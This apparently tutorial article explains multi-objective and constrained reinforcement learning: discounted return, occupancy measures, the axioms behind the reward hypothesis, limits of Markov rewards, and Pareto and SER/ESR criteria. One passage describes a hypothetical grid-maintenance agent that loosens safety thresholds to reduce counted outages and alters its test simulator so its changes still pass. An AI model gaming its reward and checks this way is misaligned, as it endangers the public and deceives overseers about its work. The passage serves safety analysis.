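# Multi-objective and constrained reinforcement learning beyond expected cumulative return

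## What does a reinforcement learning agent ordinarily maximise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its situation and picks an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and faces a new situation. With experience, it increasingly favours actions that have led to a higher total reward. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) lists robot control, game playing, patient care, lift control and water management among problems of this kind. Reinforcement learning has since also been used to train language models.

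A reinforcement learning agent nearly always looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total reward, meaning the highest total on average. Most of the field's theory and software is designed for this aim. Many tasks fit it awkwardly because they involve conflicting goals, limits that must hold, or people who gain and lose unequally. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the goals separate and looks for good trade-offs between them. Constrained reinforcement learning maximises a reward while keeping certain costs under a limit. Like ordinary reinforcement learning, both start from the Markov decision process.

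### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process has a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. It also has a reward r(s, a) for each state-action pair, a probability for each possible starting state, and a discount factor γ (gamma), where 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. If something earlier also matters, such as how much of its battery a robot has used, the modeller includes it in the state.

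A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the most general case, these probabilities can depend on everything that has happened so far. Under a stationary policy, they depend only on the current state, and if the policy is also deterministic, it always gives the same action in that state. Simpler policies also have practical advantages. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a randomised policy for treating patients would be hard to explain to practitioners.

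Once a policy is in place the process runs, and each run yields a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The return is their discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting keeps the sum finite when a run has no end, and it favours earlier rewards. In an example from Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the run stops at the next step, so an agent that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.95 looks about 20 steps, or two seconds, ahead.

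The return G is random, since both the environment and the policy may involve chance. The agent maximises the mean of G, called the expected return, J(π) = E[G], where π is the policy. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that every goal can be expressed in this form, but whether that is true is a separate question.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot must carry a parcel from a depot to a customer. A towpath along a canal gets it there in one step, but one time in ten the robot falls in. The road is safe but takes two steps. The first step goes over a hill to a crossing, where the robot can stay on the road or turn down to the last stretch of towpath, which has the same one-in-ten chance of a fall. The reward is 10 for a delivery, −20 for a fall, and −1 for the battery used on the hill. A run ends with a delivery or a fall.

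| State and action | What follows | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot, towpath | Delivery (90%) or fall (10%) | 7 |
| Depot, road | Arrival at the crossing | −1 |
| Crossing, road | Delivery | 10 |
| Crossing, towpath | Delivery (90%) or fall (10%) | 7 |

The towpath from the depot has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. With γ = 0.9, keeping to the road all the way gives −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and changing to the towpath at the crossing gives −1 + 0.9 × 7 = 5.3. So the road is best by a small margin, but this result depends on numbers that a designer chose. If γ were below 0.8, the towpath from the depot would be best, because delivery by road comes one step later and its reward would be discounted too heavily.

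The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. The action-value function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and then follows π. Under the policy of keeping to the road, the crossing has value 10 and the depot has value 8, while taking the towpath at the depot has action value 7.

### How the agent learns

The calculation for the robot ran backwards, from the crossing to the depot, and this works in general. Write V(s), without a superscript, for the highest value that any policy can reach from s. Then

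V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the Bellman equation, after Richard Bellman, who developed the method in the 1950s. The best value of a state is the reward of the best action plus the discounted best value of wherever that action leads. If the probabilities are available, one can start from any guess at V, put it into the right-hand side, take the result as the new guess, and repeat. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so that with γ = 0.9 less than a hundredth of it remains after 44 rounds.

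A learning agent usually has no table of probabilities. It has only its own experience, one step at a time, and it corrects its estimates as it goes:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here η is a small step size, and the bracket is the difference between the old estimate and the one based on the latest step. Suppose the robot keeps to the road, and its estimate for the crossing is already correct at 10, but its estimate for the depot is still 0. With η = 0.1, one trip raises the depot's estimate to 0.8, the next raises it to 1.52, and further trips bring it closer to 8. Q-learning applies the same correction to action values, replacing V(s′) with the best action value of the next state. The agent can then pick the action with the highest estimate, with an occasional random choice so that it keeps learning about the other actions.

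Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, for example the weights of a neural network, and the algorithm changes them in whatever direction raises J. The policy gradient theorem gives that direction:

∇J(θ) = E [ Q^π(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ],

up to a constant factor, with the average taken over the states and actions that the current policy visits, earlier visits weighing more. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the parameters that makes action a more likely in state s. REINFORCE, the classic algorithm of this family, runs the policy once and uses the return that actually followed each action as a stand-in for Q. Actions with a high return after them become more likely, and those with a negative one less so. Single returns are noisy (one tumble into the canal counts −20 where a delivery counts +10), so practical methods subtract a baseline,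 commonly the estimated value of the state. As Murphy explains, "actor-critic" methods learn that estimate alongside the policy: the policy is the actor and the value function the critic.

Action values depend on what the agent will do later, so learning can temporarily favour the wrong action. Suppose the robot starts out equally likely to take the road or the towpath at both the depot and the crossing. The crossing is then worth only 8.5, so the road from the depot is worth −1 + 0.9 × 8.5 = 6.65, less than the 7 of the towpath. The gradient therefore makes the towpath more likely at the depot, which is the wrong direction, while making the road more likely at the crossing. The road from the depot becomes the better choice only when the probability of taking the towpath at the crossing drops below about 37%.

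### Why the expected sum is convenient

All of these methods rely on the return being additive over time. The return from now on is the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step on, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Rewards already received are a constant that no later action can change, so given the state, the agent has no reason to consider how it got there. Roijers and colleagues stress that the Bellman equation depends explicitly on this additivity, and that standard planning and learning methods may stop working without it.

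It also follows that some stationary deterministic policy is always optimal, at least with finitely many states and actions. To prove this, Grand-Clément lets an arbitrary policy, with full memory of the past, act for one step and then receive V of the state it reaches. Its average over the available actions cannot exceed the best single action, so it cannot beat V of the state it started from. The same holds for any number of steps, and discounting shrinks whatever comes after them towards zero, so neither memory nor randomness can improve the optimal return. Other optimal policies may exist, some of them random or dependent on history, but there is no need to search for them. Even the stationary deterministic policies are too numerous to try one by one, since 20 states with 4 actions each allow about 1.1 trillion.

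### The occupancy measure

Another way of writing expected return makes the same result visible as geometry. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each pair of state and action:

μ^π(s, a) = Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a), summed over all steps t.

To get the expected return, multiply each entry by the reward for that pair and add up:

J(π) = Σ μ^π(s, a) r(s, a), summed over all pairs.

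The derivation only changes the order of summation, grouping rewards by state-action pair instead of by time. For the robot that tosses a coin at both points, the occupancies are 0.5 for each action at the depot and 0.225 for each at the crossing, because only half the runs reach the crossing, their occupancy is discounted by one step, and they then split evenly between the two actions. The expected return is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (−1) + 0.225 × 10 + 0.225 × 7 = 6.825.

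Expected return is thus linear in the occupancy measure but not always in the policy. If the robot takes the towpath with probability x at the depot and y at the crossing, its expected return is 8 − x − 2.7y + 2.7xy. The last term multiplies two of the policy's probabilities. Longer problems involve products of many more, which the occupancies already include.

In an occupancy measure, the discounted time that a policy spends in each state must equal the chance of starting there plus γ times the flow in from other states, and no entry can be negative. These conditions are also linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided solid with finitely many corners. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the convex hull of the deterministic policies' occupancy measures, which is the smallest convex shape that contains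 them. For the robot it is a triangle. There are four deterministic policies but only three corners, because a robot that takes the towpath from the depot never reaches the crossing. The corners have returns of 7, 8 and 5.3. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at some corner, which shows again that some deterministic policy is optimal. Finding that corner is a linear programme, which standard solvers can handle.

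One can also recover a policy from occupancies by dividing the entry for each action by the total for its state. In states that the policy never visits, it can choose any action. The measure needs an entry for every pair of state and action, which is far too many to list when the states are camera images, so in such problems it is useful mostly for analysis.

### Several rewards, and costs

The same construction works with more than one reward. In a multi-objective problem the environment returns a reward vector, a list with one entry per objective, and the value of a policy becomes a list of expected returns. The robot's reward already combined 10 for a parcel delivered, −1 for the hill and −20 for a fall. If we keep these separate, the towpath from the depot has an expected 0.9 deliveries, 0 units of battery used and 0.1 falls, while the road has 0.9 deliveries, 1 unit of battery used and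 no falls. The delivery figures are equal only by coincidence, since one parcel in ten never arrives on the towpath and every parcel arrives one step late on the road.

A cost is another signal of the same form as the reward, but the designer wants to keep it low. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), as is usual, the reward measures how well the agent does the task and the cost measures safety. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, put a vector of rewards and a vector of costs into one decision process and compute the expected total of each as a weighted sum over a single occupancy measure. If a move has a cost of 1 when the robot falls in and 0 otherwise, the coin-tossing robot has an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.225 = 0.0725. A limit on an expected cost, as in constrained problems, adds one more linear condition on the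 occupancies. If costs have their own discount factor, as in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, they need a separate occupancy measure.

Every quantity so far is an average, which doesn't show how outcomes vary between runs. If the robot fell on one trip in fifteen, the towpath and the road would both average exactly 8, although the road brings 8 on every trip and the towpath brings either 10 or −20. An average also doesn't show how outcomes are distributed among people. Nine parcels in ten arrive whether each household misses one in ten or one household in ten misses them all. Nor does an average show what would have happened otherwise. A trip that ends in the canal is counted as −20, but working out what the same trip would have brought by road takes a causal model.

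## Which goals cannot be expressed as maximising expected return?

Expected return leaves out a lot, but a designer can often compensate by choosing a better reward. According to the reward hypothesis, which Sutton put forward in 2004, this works for "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". *Reward is Enough* (2021), which Sutton wrote with David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, went further, arguing that one can understand intelligence itself, including perception, language and social skills, as a means of maximising reward.

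In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply to Silver and colleagues. They accept that reward may account for abilities such as imitation but deny that a single number is enough. Silver and colleagues had written that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and a preference for or against risk. They had also treated problems with several objectives as special cases that a general method would solve. Vamplew and colleagues instead treat a single reward as the special case, a list of rewards with only one entry. They add that some of the best trade-offs are not optimal under any weighted sum of the objectives, and that an agent that has learned about each objective separately can adapt almost at once when priorities change.

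They also appeal to biology. Evolution selects for reproduction, but an animal has separate drives for food, water, company and the avoidance of pain. Pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, so in their view one signal could not combine the two. This is a weak argument, because a reward can depend on how hungry and how badly hurt the animal is, provided the state includes both. Hamidi and Deacon, who also criticise scalar reward, concede in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) that having many drives does not defeat it; the issue is how the drives combine.

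### Five conditions for a reward to exist

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which goals fit the hypothesis. They define a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. One policy is better than another if, from some time onwards, the lottery it produces is always preferred. A reward captures the goal if it ranks policies in the same order.

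Four of their five axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in the 1940s that preferences satisfying those four always rank options by the expected value of some utility function.

The **completeness** axiom requires that, of any two lotteries, one is better or both are equally good. A goal that involves incomparable values violates this axiom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) mentions happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast, as pairs that may have no common scale. Incomparability is different from indifference. Someone indifferent between an apple and a banana will take whichever comes with a penny, but someone who cannot compare justice with mercy may remain undecided even if one improves slightly.

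The **transitivity** axiom requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Circular preferences violate it. Bowling and colleagues think no coherent goal has such preferences, though majority voting among three people can produce them.

**Independence.** If an apple is better than a banana, then a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails is better than one that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. The Allais paradox is the classic counterexample. Many people prefer a sure million dollars to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from both options, so independence requires the same choice in both.

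Constraints are harder to dismiss as mistakes than such choices are. Suppose the delivery robot has to use as little battery as possible while averaging at most 0.05 falls per trip. The towpath uses no battery but averages 0.1 falls, which is over the limit, so the road is better, with no falls and one unit of battery. Choosing between them with a fair coin averages 0.05 falls and half a unit of battery, which meets the limit and is better than the road. This violates independence, which requires that if the road is better than the towpath, it is also better than an even chance of either.

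**Continuity** requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The robot's goal breaks this axiom too. The coin toss is best, then the road, then the towpath. Adding any extra chance of the towpath to the coin toss raises the average above 0.05 falls and makes it worse than the road, so no mixture of the coin toss and the towpath is exactly as good as the road. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constraints can break both axioms. Strict priorities, where no gain in comfort makes up for any loss of safety, also break continuity.

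Hamidi and Deacon apply this to animals. Because body temperature and blood chemistry have lethal limits, Hamidi and Deacon regard a drive as a minimum to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximise. An animal that gathers food within a limit on risk may do best by choosing at random to forage half the time, much as the robot does best by tossing a coin. A scalar reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, so it cannot make the random policy strictly best. But the argument works only if the limit is stated as an average. An animal dies only once, and an ordinary reward can represent death as the end of all further reward.

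They also argue that completeness fails because evolution produces species in separate niches with no common ranking. This argument is less persuasive because they describe evolution as having no purpose, so it is unclear whose goal the reward fails to capture.

**Temporal γ-indifference.** Bowling and colleagues added this axiom to the other four. Put the same step t in front of two histories, A and B. The difference in utility between them must then change by a factor that depends only on t:

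u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Here u is the utility and t·A means t followed by A. Now let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t alone. The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A),

which is the discounted return, built up one step at a time. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward and a discount exist for a set of preferences exactly when all five axioms hold. The discount may vary from step to step, whereas most of reinforcement learning uses a constant.

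A goal breaks the fifth axiom if the value of what comes next depends on what came before. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses to add 0 or 1. Its goal is a high mean total with low variance. Always choosing 1 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first outcome always gives a total of 1, which is better if the goal weights variance more than twice as heavily as the mean. The agent can do this only if it has a record of the first outcome.

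Bowling and colleagues treat this as a violation of the fifth axiom and propose adding the record to the state. That makes the policy possible, but a variance penalty also violates the independence axiom, and adding more to the state cannot fix that. With a penalty of 3 per unit of variance, a sure 1 is better than a sure 0, but an even chance of 1 or 0 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is worse than a sure 0.

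### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Designers often think about behaviour rather than lotteries. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three ways to state a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of trajectories, meaning fixed-length sequences of states and actions. A ranking of trajectories could place reaching the goal safely within thirty steps above reaching a halfway point within twenty. For each way of stating a task, they found tasks that no Markov reward captures.

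One of their examples needs only two states and two actions. An agent alternates between two rooms, whatever it does, and presses either a red or a green button in each. Its task is to press a different button in each room. Two policies are acceptable (red in the first room and green in the second, or the reverse), and two are unacceptable (red in both rooms, or green in both).

Under a Markov reward, a policy's value is the sum of the values of its button presses in the two rooms. The two acceptable policies together contain the same four button presses as the two unacceptable ones, so both pairs have the same total value. If both acceptable policies are optimal, that total is twice the maximum value of a single policy. Neither unacceptable policy can exceed the maximum, so both must be optimal too. The task violates temporal indifference because whether green is right in the second room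 depends on what the agent pressed in the first.

Another example is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever that is. A less important failure occurs when two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, because no reward can make one better than the other. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, since both policies produce the same histories.

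To measure how common these failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, although the researchers warn that such trends may not hold in other environments. More sets had a suitable reward when the acceptable policies had to beat all the others but did not have to tie with each other. Dropping the tie requirement doesn't help with the two buttons, because when two pairs of policies have the same total return, the policies in one pair cannot both beat the policies in the other.

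Abel and colleagues also devised a polynomial-time algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It uses the policies' occupancy measures, so the designer must know the environment's transition probabilities. They used it to design a reward for two very cautious policies in a small grid with a fire, where the agent sometimes slipped sideways. Q-learning soon learned one of these policies from the designed reward, but it never quite matched either with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire.

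### Does the whole ranking have to match?

If the task is to follow any single stationary deterministic policy, some reward function makes that policy optimal. The designer can give a reward of 1 when the agent takes the policy's action and 0 otherwise. This is of little use, since the designer must already know the right action in every state.

Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require the reward to rank all policies in the same order as the task does, which is a higher standard than identifying the best policy. They do so because learning in a complex environment seldom reaches the optimum, and a reward that is right only about the best policy may favour the wrong one among those the agent actually finds. All three of their main results depend on this standard or a similar one, so the results do not show that an agent with an ordinary reward must end up with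 the wrong optimal policy.

The first result concerns rankings of policies that depend only on the expected return for each of several objectives. A scalar reward can reproduce such a ranking only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those returns. Two policies with equal returns on every objective must also have equal expected return under the scalar reward. Because this expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, it must be a weighted sum of the separate returns, up to an added constant. Skalse and Abate compare this to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which shows that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

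Four kinds of goal fail this test, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy already meets: strict priorities, maximising the worst of several returns, counting how many targets a policy meets, and maximising one return subject to a limit on another. So Silver and colleagues were right that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, but under this standard it can represent no other combinations.

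The second result is about risk. An agent that maximises expected return prefers an even chance of 11 or 0 to a sure 5, because the gamble averages 5.5. A cautious person would take the 5. Economists model this caution with a utility function that flattens as the total rises. With the square root, for instance, the sure 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. For a single choice, the designer can use the square roots as rewards. This no longer works when rewards add up over many steps, because the value of another 5 depends on how much the agent already has.

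Skalse and Abate proved that changing the Markov reward cannot, in general, make maximising expected return equivalent to being risk-averse about the original return. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all sequences of states and actions in the same order, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Such a change, called affine, does not alter the attitude to risk. A Markov reward therefore cannot express the standard formulas for risk aversion. This contradicts the claim in *Reward is Enough* that a scalar reward can represent them, at least if the reward is Markov.

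The proof covers all sequences, including those that cannot occur in a given environment. In a tree-shaped environment, only one path leads to each state, so the state determines the return so far and other transformations become possible. Skalse and Abate respond that using these transformations would require the designer to know the environment in detail, and that the same reward would produce different behaviour in other environments. They are unsure whether the theorem needs the condition on the discount factor γ, but in practice γ is usually 0.9 or more.

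Their third result concerns what they call modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. An example is "always be able to return to the start", which the robot can obey without ever going back to the depot. Checking whether it has obeyed requires the transition probabilities, because they determine which states it can return from.

In any one environment, an ordinary reward is enough, because the designer can list the states with no way back and penalise entering them. But if the task depends on the environment in a non-trivial way, no single reward gives the right ranking in every environment. Abel and colleagues likewise found tasks that have a suitable reward in each of several environments, but no single reward that works in all of them.

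This is a weaker kind of impossibility than the other two, and the objection to the list of states is practical. To write the list, the designer needs knowledge that reinforcement learning is meant to make unnecessary. The list may also be wrong. If the canal has steps in the robot's simulator but not in reality, a list based on the simulator will omit the canal, which is the one place from which the robot cannot return.

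### What memory and other kinds of goal recover

Many of these failures disappear once the reward can depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues point out that the first four axioms are then enough. The reward for each step can be the utility of the history up to and including that step, minus the utility of the history before it. The intermediate terms cancel in the sum, leaving only the utility of the complete history.

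Rewards that depend on history require memory, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Abel and colleagues doubt that an agent could learn from such rewards in general. Often, a small addition to the state is enough. If the state records the last button pressed, the designer can give a reward of 1 for pressing the other one. If it records the last move, a penalty for turning captures "always move in the same direction". If it includes the total so far, the reward can be the increase in the square root of that total, which makes the agent cautious in the way described above. But memory does not help with incomparable values or a limit on an average across runs, because these break other axioms.

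Another approach uses several rewards and sets a minimum expected return for each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that this can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, provided no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one. The occupancy measures of deterministic policies are corners of a polytope, so a hyperplane can separate any one of them from the others. Each hyperplane corresponds to one reward with a minimum expected return.

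Two rewards are enough for the two-button example. In Miura's solution, each green press gives +1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and red gives 0 on both. With γ = 0.9, the acceptable policies have a first return of about 5.3 or 4.7, while pressing red in both rooms gives 0 and pressing green in both gives 10. Only the two acceptable policies have a first return of at least 2 and a second return of at least −8.

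That guarantee holds only for deterministic policies. An agent that tosses a coin for every press has returns of 5 and −5, so it meets both bounds even though its buttons match half the time. The method may also need as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies. Miura notes that one reward can often rule out several of these policies, but gives no algorithm for finding the rewards.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating a goal. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they proved whether the first can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the second can. Four familiar ones have different blind spots:

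| Way of stating the goal | How it scores a policy | A ranking it cannot produce |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted sum | One in which a tiny change of policy causes a jump in value |
| Reward machine | The same, but rewards can depend on a finite record of past events | One with the same kind of jump |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a formula with terms such as "always" or "eventually" is true of the run | A strict order of three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment |
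| Limit-average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | One based only on differences early in the run |

Even a simple goal such as "never fall" can produce these jumps. If a robot keeps making trips for ever, with any fixed chance of falling on each one, however small, it will eventually fall with probability 1. A robot with no chance of falling never will, so the goal completely separates two almost identical policies. Some goals cannot be expressed as any score averaged over individual runs, such as making an event at least 50% likely with no credit for going higher.

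Subramani and colleagues found formalisms that can express every goal covered by the formalisms below them in the comparison, but they suspect that none of these more expressive formalisms is practical to optimise in general. One applies an arbitrary function to the expected returns of several rewards. To express every goal it can, it needs a separate reward for each combination of state, action and next state, which makes 1,600 rewards for 20 states and 4 actions.

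### Rewards that are expressible but wrong

Even if a suitable reward exists, the designer still has to find it. It is not obvious how large the penalty for a scuffed wall or a dropped fork should be, so in practice an agent maximises a proxy that approximates what the designer wants. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a fixed proxy becomes dangerous once the agent is capable enough. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. An outcome can be an entire record of events, so their argument does not depend on the limits of Markov rewards.

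In one thought experiment, an agent maintains the software of a power grid. Its reward depends on how few outages occur and on whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but there are too many other possible failures to list. An agent that changed the code at random would do little damage, because getting a harmful change accepted takes skill.

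The theorem behind the argument gives a minimum for how much information a safe proxy must contain:

I ≥ (1/p) · D(v ‖ u)

Here I is the number of bits the proxy carries about the designer's true reward, and v is the lowest average true reward that counts as safe. u is slightly above what the designer would get from an agent that maximised an unrelated reward. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between two biased coins with chances v and u, and it grows as u approaches zero. p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If p is small, the proxy has to cover many safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

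With v = 0.5, u = 0.001 and p equal to one in a million, the bound is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues consider far more extreme values. In the power-grid example, they suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues' theorem also assumes that knowing the true reward of one outcome does not help predict the reward of any other. Real preferences are more regular, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. An extended version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of outcomes. Their argument that the bound stays large even then assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. This is a strong assumption, because avoiding a blackout is usually easier than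 bringing about one particular outcome without a blackout.

Marklund and colleagues conclude that an agent with a fixed proxy should not maximise it without restraint. They prove that, under mild conditions, even a proxy with very little information can improve on the agent's original behaviour if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to that behaviour. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its pretrained version or stop training early. Such limits also restrict how useful the agent can become, so Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the reward as people see what the agent does. They leave open when such updating would prevent a catastrophe, and when a system is safe once it has stopped learning and no longer explicitly maximises any reward.

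## What can "best" mean when there are several objectives?

A policy with several objectives has a list of expected returns, one for each objective, and such lists have no natural order. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a company that mines two minerals, say copper and zinc. Suppose a day's work yields 10 tonnes of copper at one site, 10 tonnes of zinc at another, and 4 tonnes of each at a mixed site. The policies of mining at each site are then worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4).

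### The Pareto front and the convex coverage set

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. A site worth (3, 4) would not be on the front, because the mixed site dominates it. But none of the three sites dominates another, so all three are on the front if the company must choose one of them.

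Scoring the sites by a weighted sum rules out more of them. With weight w on copper and 1 − w on zinc, the copper, zinc and mixed sites score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two scores is always 5 or more, so the mixed site is never the best choice. A convex coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best policy for every choice of weights. Here, the copper and zinc sites form such a set.

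If the company sells its ore on the open market, a weighted sum is enough. The weights are the market prices, and the company should mine whichever mineral has the higher price. In the example of Roijers and colleagues, however, the owner prefers the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients who want different things. That owner must have a non-linear utility function, and by Skalse and Abate's theorem on weighted sums, no scalar reward ranks all policies the way such a function does.

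If the company tosses a coin each morning to choose between the copper and zinc sites, it averages (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4). Roijers and colleagues show that, in general, random mixtures of policies from a convex coverage set can match or dominate every other policy. If some policy had averages beyond all of these mixtures, it would beat every policy in the set for some choice of weights, which is impossible because the set contains a best policy for every choice of weights. So the company has to compute the full Pareto front only if its utility may be non-linear and it refuses to choose at random. This argument applies only to averages, which are not always what matters.

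### Judging the average or judging each run

Suppose the company uses its ore to make an alloy that takes equal amounts of copper and zinc. The useful quantity is then the smaller of the two, u(x, y) = min(x, y). There are two ways to apply this function to a policy whose return G is a list:

Scalarised expected return (SER) = u(E[G])

Expected scalarised return (ESR) = E[u(G)]

SER is the utility of the average return, while ESR is the average of the utilities of individual runs. The policies compare as follows when each run is one day.

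| Policy | Average tonnes (copper, zinc) | Best for some weights? | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper site | (10, 0) | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Zinc site | (0, 10) | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between the two | (5, 5) | Only tied, at equal weights | 5 | 0 |
| Mixed site | (4, 4) | No | 4 | 4 |

If the company can store ore, SER is the right criterion, because a surplus of copper on one day makes up for a shortage on another. If it has to use the ore the same day, the coin toss never produces any alloy, and the mixed site is best. With a weighted sum, the two criteria always agree.

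The choice between scalarised expected returns (SER) and expected scalarised returns (ESR) depends on how people will use the policy. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns* (Hayes, 2022) compares two rules for a power station that burns fossil fuel. An annual cap on carbon dioxide lets clean days compensate for dirty ones, so SER fits, but a daily cap requires ESR. ESR also fits when a patient gets only one chance at a treatment, since the average over other patients doesn't help if the treatment goes badly.

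ESR also makes it harder to discard policies before the utility function is known. The coin toss has the same averages as an imaginary site that yields 5 tonnes of each mineral every day, but under ESR the coin toss scores 0 and the site scores 5. Hayes concludes that expected returns are not enough to compare policies under ESR when the utility function is unknown, and instead keeps the whole distribution of returns for each policy.

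A third possibility is to apply the utility function at every step and add up the results. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) recommends this when a combination of rewards matters at the moment it occurs, for example because it is dangerous. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from D. J. White that shows the difference. It has a single state and three actions, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With γ = 0.9, always taking the balanced action gives a return of (10, 10). Alternating between the other two gives about (15.8, 14.2), which is better on both objectives. Both returns are deterministic, so alternating is better under both SER and ESR. But if utility is the smaller reward at each step, alternating scores 0 every time, and the balanced action is better, with a total of 10.

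### Who supplies the utility function, and when

Roijers and colleagues reason that somebody always ends up choosing one policy, whether by formula or by judgement. Their utility-based approach uses what is known about that choice to work out which policies are worth computing. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a procedure. The designers collect what they can about the user's preferences and ask whether random policies are acceptable. For instance, a dam that sometimes opens its gates at random is unacceptable however good its average performance is. The answers determine whether the agent should learn one policy, a convex coverage set or a Pareto front. The designers pick an algorithm only after settling this, along with a way for the user to choose if there are several policies. The older approach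 takes the Pareto front as the answer from the start, although it may be very large and contain many policies the user would never want.

If the utility function is available before training, one policy is enough. Sometimes the function becomes known only later. Roijers and colleagues describe a transport system that has to balance delays against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes daily. Its planners can compute a set of policies in advance and pick one each day based on the current price. In other cases, nobody writes the function down. If a faster train line would spoil a beautiful view, a committee may find it easier to choose between actual plans than to decide how much the view is worth.

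Hayes and colleagues add cases in which preferences emerge or change over time. The agent may ask the user to rank solutions while it is still learning, or a new government may want different military equipment. Users may also discover that an objective was missing. A city might treat total pollution as one objective, see that a policy concentrates pollution around a school, and make pollution near schools a separate objective.

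The main argument for this approach is that engineers should not settle trade-offs that belong to others. Engineers usually write a single reward, watch what the agent does, and adjust the reward until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this search is half-blind and leaves those trade-offs to the engineers. As evidence they cite two studies of a wet clutch, a part that should engage quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions and found better policies than the first.

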